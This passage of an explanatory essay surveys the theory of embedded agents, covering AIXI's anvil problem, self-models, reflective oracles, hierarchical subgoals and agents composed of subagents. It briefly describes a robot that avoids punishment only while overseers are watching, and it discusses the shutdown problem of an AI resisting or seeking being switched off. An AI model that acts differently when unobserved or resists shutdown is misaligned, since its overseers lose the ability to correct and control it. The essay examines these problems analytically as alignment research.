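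The robot is in Emmy's position. If tonight's software update will change how it handles a wrench, it will mispredict tomorrow's repair unless it takes the update into account. But this doesn't show that every agent needs a self-model. An agent smaller than its world has to leave most of the world out of its model, and it can leave itself out too if its goals never depend on facts about itself, just as it can leave out a basement it never visits. Demski and Garrabrant's paper informally surveys the problems a theory of such agents would have to solve, and doesn't try to prove that they all need self-models.

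### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It begins with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI then shifts weight towards the environments that best predict its observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

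AIXI considers only worlds that a program could generate, but no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, describes the anvil problem, which might arise if somebody built a robot that approximated AIXI. The robot could learn that anvils flatten things, including its own casing, but still expect to go on observing and acting afterwards. It might therefore drop an anvil on its head to see what happened. Bensinger thinks sensors on every transistor wouldn't solve this, because the robot would predict the readings correctly and still assume that its future actions would come from its usual calculation,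 whatever happened to the transistors.

Engineers could instead reduce the robot's reward whenever it lifts the anvil. Bensinger replies that this teaches the robot what its trainers punish, and they may not punish every dangerous action. The robot could also notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, and try the anvil again when nobody is there.

Some commenters on the post weren't convinced. One pointed out that small children would make this mistake too if their parents didn't watch them. Another imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. Whenever one breaks, AIXI loses its cameras and motors there, and the effect on its reward could teach it to protect its machines. This is a good answer for partial damage, but AIXI would still have no experience of losing the last machine.

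Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI has an implicit estimate of its chance of death. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the chance that it will observe nothing more and never act again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death the same as entering a state with zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, but seek it if the range is shifted to −1 to 0. This shift would not change the agent's behaviour if its probabilities always added up to 1.

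However, AIXI's estimate of the risk falls towards zero for as long as it survives, whatever the true risk is. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two possibilities, that its surroundings are safe and that they kill it with a probability of 10 percent at every step. Its estimate of the risk starts at 5 percent per step and falls to about 1 percent after it survives 20 steps. If the surroundings are dangerous, only about one such agent in eight survives that long, but each one that does has become confident that they are safe. AIXI may still assign a high risk to actions it has never taken, so it could avoid the anvil while expecting to live forever.

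*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the missing 0.03 could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. The mathematics fits both interpretations, so it doesn't settle whether AIXI represents death.

A modified version of AIXI may need even less. At each step it recalculates what it should have done so far, and it can see in a mirror what its body actually did. If engineers hold a magnet near its processor and its arm moves the wrong way, it can learn that magnets cause such mismatches. It could then infer that an anvil would cause a permanent one. It represents only that some events stop its choices from taking effect, not that a processor produces those choices. If this works, an agent can avoid the anvil with only the second grade of self-in-world model, a model of what happens to its actions.

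### How a model can contain its owner

Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of the workshop would have to include the robot, the model in the robot's memory, the robot inside that model, and so on without end. Also, if the robot's memory holds a trillion bits, a full record of its contents would take up all of them and leave no room for the workshop.

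This rules out a self-model that is complete in every detail, but not self-reference. Programmers can write a program that prints its own source code, and a robot could likewise store its own design, which is much shorter than the full contents of its memory. The robot usually couldn't use the design to predict its decisions in advance, though, because it would have to run the design, which takes as long as making the decision.

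The easiest remedy is a partial model. A dot on a map records only the robot's location, and its error rate is a single number. Such a model can be useful without containing a copy of itself.

Another difficulty, besides size, is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine drawing a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who can predict each other face a similar problem, because each wants to prove the other's prediction wrong. The standard solution in game theory is for each player to choose at random with equal probability. Each can then know the other's odds exactly without gaining an advantage.

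Reflective oracles extend this solution to computer programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half, even if that program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program asks about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle is correct.

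Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced these oracles in 2015. An agent like AIXI that has such an oracle can consider worlds containing other agents of its own kind. A program can approximate the oracle by giving answers that eventually stop changing, although nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but see a serious limitation in its assumption of unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

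### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to have it predict its actions by the same method as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version and found that it can fail in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the action just taken. For certain sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on the right answer. No program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment.

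Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a whole theory on self-prediction. Their agents consider possible universes, each of which includes both the agent and its environment. If h is everything that has happened so far, a the agent's next action and e what it observes next, its predictions split into two factors:

P(a, e | h) = P(a | h) × P(e | h, a)

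Meulemans and colleagues call P(a | h) the self-model and P(e | h, a) the environment model. The self-model belongs to the third grade because it predicts what the agent will choose. If the agent initially gives some weight to the universe it is actually in, both models become accurate over time. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its initial weights. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles and with an alternative of their own.

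The ideal planner in this theory has a self-model but doesn't use it to plan. It uses its environment model to work out the best action at every future point, so it doesn't need to predict its own behaviour separately. The self-model becomes useful when the agent can't plan that far. A one-step planner considers each possible next action, uses the self-model to predict how it would act afterwards, and picks the action with the best predicted result. Its record then contains slightly better choices than its old habits would have produced, and the self-model learns to predict further improvement. A planner that looks k steps ahead comes to act as if it looked 2k steps ahead, then further still. Under additional assumptions, its behaviour approaches that of the ideal planner.

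Catt and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with an agent called Self-AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares it to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally depended on assumptions they hadn't justified. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes those assumptions by having the agent occasionally act at random, and proves that it becomes close to optimal.

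This argument supports the third grade as a way to plan with less computation. It doesn't show that an agent needs the third grade to perform well, since the ideal planner performs at least as well without consulting its self-model. The reduction is also relative to an infinite search, and these agents still have far more computing power than any real machine.

Meulemans and colleagues also describe a benefit for agents that meet others like themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows it is playing against an identical copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and cooperate. Self-AIXI can't reason this way, because it updates its beliefs about itself and about its environment separately. Decision theorists have long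 disagreed about whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action brings about, so it defects even against a copy. The benefit therefore depends on the agent's decision rule as well as its self-model.

Too much self-knowledge can also do harm. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't calculate how much money to expect from taking the $10, because the calculation divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof can do even worse. In logic, any statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true if the agent doesn't take it. So the agent can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and therefore take the $5.

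Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring the agent to give every action a nonzero probability, but this doesn't guarantee sensible predictions. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left.

### Does a world model bring a self-model with it?

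Nayebi argues that an agent can predict the next state well only if it represents what its own actions do, so a good world model brings a good self-model "by construction".

This holds for the first two grades if the state includes the agent's position, but not for the third. The agent's choice of action is a separate factor, as in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, and one can change it without changing the world model. A careful robot and one that often misreads the seventh step of a repair could share a perfect model of what each motor command does.

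Nayebi's claim is more plausible for larger-scale actions. If the action is "attempt step seven" rather than a single motor command, its chance of success depends partly on how well the robot carries it out. An accurate world model then has to include the effect of the robot's mistakes, but that model still doesn't predict which step the robot will choose to attempt.

The essay that lists six traits of goal-directedness allows for a sophisticated world model, learned from third-person data, that leaves out the system itself and its outputs. This claim is compatible with Nayebi's, despite the apparent contradiction, because Nayebi's agents have to act to succeed, whereas a system that learns to forecast traffic from old recordings has no actions to model. The system would need to model its forecasts once drivers began to rely on them, since a forecast that a road will be empty can attract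 drivers to it.

Nayebi also suggests that robust agency implies at least a minimal form of consciousness. He reasons that capable agents must have world models, and therefore self-models, and that agents as competent as people at the same tasks must develop internal representations that match ours. He says he hasn't proved the step to consciousness and regards it as a major open question. One problem is that a world model guarantees only the first two grades of self-model, and a map with a dot on it already has the first. He also accepts that consciousness might depend on how these components fit together, though he thinks this is unlikely.

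### When it pays to know one's own mistakes

Suppose a repair takes five steps, and one failure ruins it. Each step works with probability 0.9 if the robot sends the right commands, so a robot that always sent them would complete the repair with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The actual robot sends the wrong commands in one step out of nine, which always makes that step fail. Its chance of success is therefore 0.8 at each step and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for the whole repair. It could instead look for the engineer, with a 0.5 probability of success, but it has time to do only one.

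If the robot had a perfect world model but no knowledge of its own mistakes, it would compare 0.59 with 0.5 and start the repair, although looking for the engineer is the better plan. Its regret relative to a flawless robot is about 0.45, when it could have been 0.15. The table below makes the same comparison for repairs of other lengths.

| Steps in the repair | Chance for a flawless robot | Chance for this robot | Does self-knowledge change the plan? |
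|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | no, it should try the repair |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 | yes |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.26 | yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.21 | no, it should find the engineer |

Knowing its error rate helps the robot only with repairs of four to six steps. For shorter repairs, a robot that overrates itself still makes the right choice, and for longer ones even a flawless robot should find the engineer. The robot doesn't need a precise estimate either. For a five-step repair, it only has to know whether its chance of success at each step is above or below 0.87.

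If the robot had attempted many five-step repairs, it could manage without a separate self-model by storing the fact that they succeed about a third of the time. That figure combines its own mistakes with the difficulty of the job. *A Model-Free Universal AI* is mainly about an agent called AIQI that works roughly this way. AIQI predicts how valuable its own actions will be, and is proved to become close to optimal in almost the same way as the modified Self-AIXI. But the stored figure helps little when the robot first meets a three-step repair. A robot that knows it completes each step with probability 0.8 can calculate that its chance of completing all three is 0.51 and go ahead.

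The method behind the world-model theorems could establish a stronger need in cases like this. Suppose we vary the robot's chance of finding the engineer and observe when it stops attempting the repair. If it always chooses the better plan, it will switch when that chance passes 0.33, so we can infer its chance of repairing successfully from its choices. Any robot that makes these choices well must contain that information. As with the world model, though, the information could be in a table of choices rather than in a part of the robot that represents its abilities.

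### Hostile surroundings and self-maintenance

A more speculative argument is that an agent can stay competent in changeable or hostile surroundings only if it actively maintains a self distinct from them. This argument has parallels in biology and economics.

Predators, prey and financial traders all do worse when others can predict them, so they benefit from considering how they look from outside. This is a good reason to have some of the third grade, but an agent can also protect itself by being unpredictable. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal chances, and this takes no self-model. However, such a player can't exploit other players' mistakes.

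Another part of the argument is that thinking takes time and computation. In the eighteenth century, teams of people calculated tables for navigators in advance, because an answer that came too late could wreck a ship. An agent that must decide what is worth thinking about needs some way to weigh the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks, and the argument identifies the self with whatever bears those drawbacks. Nivel and colleagues had a similar reason for requiring AERA to model its own use of computing time. But a fixed rule, such as stopping after ten seconds, also limits the time spent thinking, so a self-model is worth having only if its advantage over such a rule outweighs the computation it needs.

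The argument also appeals to living things. A bacterium keeps itself distinct from the surrounding water by holding its internal salt concentrations within narrow limits. I think this counts against the claim that agents must *represent* themselves, since the bacterium has no nervous system and manages with simple feedback. Most robots also have people to repair them and restore their software from backups, so they don't need to maintain themselves to keep working. The argument is stronger for machines that have to run for years without help.

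Its last part borrows from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because employing people is often cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. By analogy, a self is an arrangement that lets the competing parts of an agent cooperate with little bargaining. That would be a reason for an agent to have some way of settling conflicts between its parts, but it would apply equally if none of those parts had a model of the whole.

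## Arguments for levels of subgoals, for conflict between them and for a shared representation

The computation needed for planning grows quickly as plans get longer. Suppose the maintenance robot needs 12 actions to get a machine running and has four choices at each step, which gives 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. If it already has the subgoals of opening the panel by the fourth action and fitting a new fuse by the eighth, it can search each stretch of four actions separately. Each stretch has 4⁴, or 256, sequences, so the robot has to examine only 3 × 256 = 768, about 22,000 times fewer. Most arguments that agents need levels of subgoals rest on reductions of this kind.

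### When subgoals save work

The calculation assumes that the robot already has good subgoals. If it had to choose the two intermediate states from 150 candidates, and ran a new search for every ordered pair, it would examine about 17 million sequences and save nothing. It could reduce that number by reusing the results for each stretch, but a shortlist of candidates would still help greatly.

The problem also has to split into subgoals that can be solved independently. Suppose the quickest way to open the panel breaks the clip that holds the fuse. The search for a way to open the panel then succeeds but leaves no way to fit the fuse. A standard example of this difficulty in planning research is the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again to get B onto C.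 A planner that puts B on C first traps A under both blocks. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner misses this if it finishes one subgoal before planning for the other.

The figure of 16.8 million also overstates how much work planning takes without subgoals, because many sequences lead to the same situation. If the 12 actions are steps north, south, east or west across an open floor, the robot can reach only 265 squares in 11 steps or fewer. A robot that remembers which squares it has already considered therefore has at most 1,060 moves to examine. Adding subgoals every four steps reduces that maximum to 300, which is a factor of about 3.5 instead of 22,000. Subgoals help much more with jobs like assembly, where different sequences usually leave the parts in different arrangements.

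### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh precisely defined abstract actions, which they called options, in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For the option "walk to the end of the corridor", a robot can start anywhere in the corridor. The policy is to step forward and steer around obstacles, and the probability of stopping is 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else.

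An agent can learn which options to choose in much the same way as it learns about single actions:

1. It picks an option that it can start in its current state s.
2. It follows the option's policy until the option stops, k steps later, in a state s′.
3. It adds up the reward r that it collected on the way, counting later rewards slightly less.
4. It moves its estimate of the option's value, Q(s, o), towards what it has just experienced.

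The last step uses the formula

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where α sets how fast the estimate moves, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and the maximum is the value of the best option available in s′. Suppose the corridor takes 20 steps, the robot collects no reward on the way, and the best option at the end has a value of 1. With γ at 0.99, the walk is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new one is 0.53. The robot has learned something about a 20-step walk from one update, without assigning a value to any of the squares in between.

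Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the saving on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A planner that used only single steps worked out the value of squares one step further from the goal on each pass over the map. When the planner also had options for walking from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways, it advanced a room at a time and reached every room in two passes.

The researchers wrote those hallway options themselves, so the demonstration shows the benefit of good options but not how an agent finds them. Options can also make an agent's plans worse. If the robot can only walk to the end of the corridor, it can't stop at the engineer's door halfway along. The usual remedy is to keep single actions available as options that last one step. The longer options then don't change the best achievable result, but they can reduce the computation needed to find it.

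### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon gave a more general argument for levels in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the unfinished piece in his hands falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

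If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a piece, Tempus finishes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts. He has to add a piece about 2.3 million times, on average, for each watch he completes. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but each takes only about 10.6 additions on average, or some 1,170 in total. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.)

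Simon used the story to explain why complex things in nature so often consist of parts within parts. He argued that structures with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose work gets interrupted. If somebody calls the robot away after step seven of a repair, it can resume from "panel open", provided that state is stable and the robot has recorded it.

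He also described systems he called nearly decomposable, in which parts of the same unit affect each other strongly and parts of different units only weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly between neighbouring cubicles but slowly between rooms, so one needs only each room's average temperature to predict how one room affects another over a day. In a nearly decomposable workshop, the robot can ignore the corridor while it removes bolts, and can afterwards represent the result of that work as a single fact, that the panel is open.

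The argument depends on the world having this structure, and Simon acknowledged that the evidence may be biased, because people may fail to notice or understand any complex systems that aren't hierarchical. Someone who looks for levels inside a network could likewise fail to notice or understand structure that isn't hierarchical.

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) treats systems as stacks of layers and proves that the lower layers limit how far the higher ones can adapt. For example, if engineers have fixed a robot's grip routine for one size of bolt, the robot can't repair a machine with another size, however it revises its repair plan. The paper compares AI systems whose lower layers stay fixed in use to inflexible bureaucracies. This is a good reason to let the lower layers learn if an agent has layers, but it doesn't show that an agent must have them.

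These arguments all support the claim that levels of subgoals are often the most efficient way to pursue long-term goals with limited computation, at least in a world that divides into loosely connected parts. They don't show that levels are logically necessary, because a system with enough memory or a fast enough search can do without them.

### How subgoals come to conflict

Dividing a job into subgoals saves work because each part can ignore most of the others, but this also allows the parts to conflict. To train a routine for opening panels, engineers need a measure of how well it is doing, such as bolts removed per minute. A search routine might be measured by the time taken to find the engineer, and a charging routine by how full it keeps the battery. Each measure makes sense on its own, but the robot would have to stay at the machine to score best on the first and at the charger to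 score best on the last.

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), the psychologist Muraven describes how this can waste resources. Progress towards one goal can move the system further from another, so it turns to the neglected goal and undoes what it has just achieved. If the robot always attends to its most urgent need, its need for power will grow as it works until it exceeds the urgency of the repair, and the robot will set off for the charger. After a few steps, the neglected repair will become more urgent and the robot will turn back. It could use up its battery walking back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by making the robot switch only when one need exceeds the other by a good margin, which takes one line of code and no sophisticated weighing of goals.

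### Committees and contracts

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a rational agent can stay divided or must eventually act on a single set of priorities. The standard view in economics is that a consistent agent maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent can compare any two. Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that this demands too much. Someone might keep a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keep a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. This person has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. If they were indifferent, they would be willing to swap either pizza for the other.

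The same choices could come from a committee of two members who each have a veto. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so they never agree to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, but they both agree to swap either for a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth shows that for any finite set of options, a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences that don't run in a circle. The minimum number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

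Committees can also reproduce preferences that depend on history. Wentworth gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He argues that financial markets also have preferences of this kind. In his account, markets are hard to exploit, but their collective choices depend on which traders have the money, which depends on earlier events. He suggests that people may also behave like committees of negotiating subagents.

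Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) credit Nate Soares with the objection that committee members would do better to sign a contract. Their example uses the following utilities.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose half the time the pair have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both give up these vetoes in advance, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

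If they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time, the same contract is bad for David, whose average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by having John always give up his veto and David give up his at random, with a probability of one third. They then get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. After enough contracts, the committee acts on a complete ranking, as if it had a single utility function. The members needn't negotiate for this to happen, since a designer, evolution or a training process could make the same change to an agent's preferences.

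They describe the argument as informal and list several weaknesses. For instance, it holds only if the members agree about which offers are likely and bargaining doesn't break down. It also treats the members as short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign. Agreements about irreversible choices are also hard to enforce. Two castaways who expect a boat with room for one might agree to toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

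Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can avoid foreseeable losses without completing its preferences, but it has to compare whole plans instead of single swaps. Suppose the pair hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. Both prefer ending with pepperoni to ending with mushroom, so they rule out keeping the mushroom and accept the first swap. If they instead start with pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy and then for mushroom, they may accept the first swap but must refuse the second, because they gave up pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Petersen's rule for such choices also works when the agent is uncertain about what it will be offered.

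Wentworth replied in the comments that an agent following this rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it may still choose the water tomorrow. When options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices can narrow its later ones, but Petersen proves a limit on how much.

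The two care about this because of the shutdown problem, the problem of building an AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Elliott Thornley proposed giving such a system no preference between shutting down earlier and later. Wentworth's question about behaviour matters more for that purpose than whether the agent regarded several plans as acceptable beforehand. But Petersen seems to be right on the narrower point that the threat of foreseeable loss doesn't force an agent to unify its preferences.

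An agent can choose like a committee without containing competing parts, because many mechanisms could produce the same pattern of choices. A robot programmed to finish whichever job it started will not leave a repair to begin a search, or the reverse. It chooses like a committee of two members with vetoes, but its program could consist of a single rule. Conversely, a robot that maximises one utility function could contain a dozen routines that compete for control of its arm, as long as some mechanism resolves their conflicts so that the robot's choices still maximise that function.

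### Agents made of agents

A subgoal differs from a subagent, though both suggest a hierarchy. The subgoal "open the panel" matters to the robot only as a way to repair the machine, so the robot should drop it once somebody else has repaired the machine. A department of a company is a subagent, and it may well keep defending its budget after the company no longer needs the department.

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as companies, states and perhaps individual minds. Game theory covers both players and coalitions, but usually treats them as different kinds of mathematical object. Kulveit wants a theory that uses one kind of object at every level, represents goals and beliefs, and can describe conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains power at the expense of its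 parts. He has in mind AI systems that might develop one part concerned with helping the user and another with avoiding harm. He observes that some people handle such conflicts by suppressing many of their own motives, in a sort of internal dictatorship, while others look for arrangements that satisfy most of them.

Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict its behaviour. By this test a university's tea appreciation society is an agent, though a weaker one than any of its members. The test is a sensible way to choose a description, but it can't establish that a network has separate parts, for the same reason that the committee example can't.

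Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain with one another. The agent also has a drive to make its goals simpler and more systematic, which must bargain with the goals it would simplify. A goal that gained influence early may keep it after cleverer goals appear, much as people still honour some of their childhood ambitions. Ngo calls the idea speculative. It requires subagents that have some awareness of their situation and can make agreements that later versions of the agent will keep without enforcement. He also warns that when many subagents have a say in every decision, the boundaries between them break down, as they do between departments in ageing organisations.

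Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove theorems about one part of this programme in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare by the logarithm of the probabilities it assigns. They show that, with three or more possible outcomes, a group can combine its members' distributions so that every member is strictly better off, if it multiplies the distributions together, with weights, and rescales the result to add up to 1. No such combination exists if the group averages the distributions or if there are only two possible outcomes.

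For example, suppose that a member's welfare is its average score over the outcomes that actually occur, and that two routines in the robot assign these probabilities to the three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Repair routine | Safety routine | Simple average | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Keep testing it | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
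| Switch it off | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Each routine has an average score of −0.67 when it acts on its own distribution. The simple average lowers this to −2.33, because it gives each routine a substantial chance of the outcome that routine scores lowest. The weighted product concentrates on the outcome that scores well with both routines and raises the average score to −0.60. If the robot could only repair the machine or leave it, there would be no such compromise, and at least one routine would not gain.

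The theorems establish that coalitions that benefit every member can exist, but they don't establish that every capable agent is a coalition. A simple chess program, for example, pursues its goal very well by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with one formula, and no part of it has aims of its own. The division into smaller agents also has to stop somewhere, presumably at parts so simple that calling them agents explains little about them.

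### Conflict as a safeguard

Muraven proposes that an artificial agent should have several independent goals that compete for control, because people have such goals and the competition keeps them from pursuing any one thing to excess.

He writes that people's goals form levels, with a few permanent ones at the top, such as avoiding harm and getting on with others. People can't satisfy all of these at once. Psychologists explain the choice between them mainly by the value of each outcome and the chance of achieving it. Habit, cues in the surroundings and how near the outcome seems also play a part, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They switch goals when they succeed, when they get stuck, or when something more important comes up. Suppressing the other goals also gets harder as people tire, so over time they become more likely to switch even when the work is going well.

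An agent built this way would be distractible and less efficient, and would sometimes give up, as Muraven admits. But it would also eventually abandon a hopeless repair or an obsession, and it would be less sensitive to a mistake in any one of its goals. This last benefit depends on how the agent combines its goals. If ten goals each contribute a score between 0 and 1 to an average, a faulty goal can change the result by at most 0.1. Without a limit on the scores, one faulty goal can outweigh the other nine.

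His claim that such a system would be innately aligned with human goals is less convincing. His list of human motives includes dominance and increasing one's resources, which most people would not want in a powerful machine. He also counts it as a strength that removing a goal after training would wreck the system, but this would be a serious drawback if the goal turned out to be harmful. The proposal rests on an analogy with people, and he offers no experiment comparing his design with a simpler one. An engineer worried about obsessive behaviour could instead give the robot a time limit for each job.

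### A common measure and a common description

Once an agent has several subgoals, something has to determine which one controls its body. A natural argument for an integrated representation is that the agent must compare its subgoals, which it can do only if it describes them in the same terms and values them on the same scale. However, an agent could meet one of these two requirements without the other.

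Suppose the robot has a 0.7 chance of completing an easy repair and a 0.4 chance of completing a hard one. It has a 0.9 chance of finding the engineer in time if the engineer is near, and a 0.5 chance if not. It has time for only one attempt, and the four combinations of repair difficulty and engineer distance are equally common.

| | Engineer near | Engineer far |
|---|---|---|
| Easy repair | find the engineer (0.9) | repair (0.7) |
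| Hard repair | find the engineer (0.9) | find the engineer (0.5) |

A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds 55 percent of the time, one that always looks for the engineer succeeds 70 percent, and one that always makes the best choice succeeds 75 percent. To do better than 70 percent, the robot has to take the circumstances into account, but it doesn't need a shared description to reach 75. The repair routine can estimate its chance of success from the bolts, and the search routine can estimate its chance from the corridors. A switch can then use these estimates as a common measure of value and pick the routine with the higher one.

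The arrangement fails when a fact that one routine tracks affects another's chance of success. If the distant engineer has taken the only spare fuse, an easy repair becomes impossible. The repair routine has no information about engineers and still reports 0.7, so the robot attempts a repair that can't succeed. Designers could fix this by adding a connection from the search routine to the repair routine. But ten routines have 90 possible one-way connections, and a single store that every routine can read and write soon becomes simpler. The case for a shared description therefore also rests on simplicity, and it gets stronger the more the agent's subgoals interact. Nayebi's results on blocks of tasks and changing conditions specify what an agent must remember, but not whether it keeps everything in one place.

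Designers can combine subgoals in several ways. The options framework uses a single value function, the Q(s, o) described above, which estimates how much reward the agent will eventually get if it starts option o in state s. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never does worse by checking these values while an option is running and stopping early when another option becomes more valuable. For example, the robot can abandon its walk down the corridor when the engineer appears at a side door. This method requires accurate values, and the checking uses some of the computation that options were meant to save.

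In a bidding system, each routine bids for control and the highest bidder gets it. The routines share a currency, but each can keep its own descriptions. To discourage inflated bids, the system can charge the winner its bid and pay it whatever reward follows. A repair routine that keeps bidding 0.9 for jobs worth 0.6 loses 0.3 on each and eventually runs out of funds. AERA's scheduler ranks jobs in a similar way, but without payments.

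A shared workspace gives the routines a common description but no common scale of value. Speech-recognition researchers built such systems in the 1970s, in which specialised programs posted guesses about sounds and words on a "blackboard" that the others could use. Bernard Baars later based a theory of consciousness on a similar idea, in which many specialised processes compete for a small workspace whose contents reach all the rest. A workspace can make the fact that the engineer has the fuse available to every routine, but the system still needs a rule to decide which items get in and which routine acts on them.

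| Mechanism | What the routines share | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single value function | a description and a measure of value | one bad estimate can mislead every choice |
| Bidding | a measure of value | a routine can bid wrongly because of facts it lacks |
| Shared workspace | a description | needs a separate rule for choosing |
| Fixed priorities | only the body they control | the best order may depend on circumstances |

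Rodney Brooks built robots that used fixed priorities. Separate layers of control connected the sensors to the motors, and some layers could override others. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places it had seen in the distance, all without a shared map.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks described a robot called Herbert that collected drink cans from people's offices. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The two parts coordinated through the robot's body, so they did not need an internal description of the can.

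Fixed priorities are enough when the same subgoal should always come first. A robot about to hit someone should stop, regardless of the repair. Fixed priorities can also be good enough when the best order depends on circumstances. The robot that always looks for the engineer succeeds only five percentage points less often than the ideal one, and some employers would accept that to get a simpler machine. The loss grows as a system has to trade off more goals in more kinds of situation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's search drone, for example, can't use a fixed ranking of its three aims, because a little extra coverage is worth some energy but not all of it.

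### Unity and standing conflict

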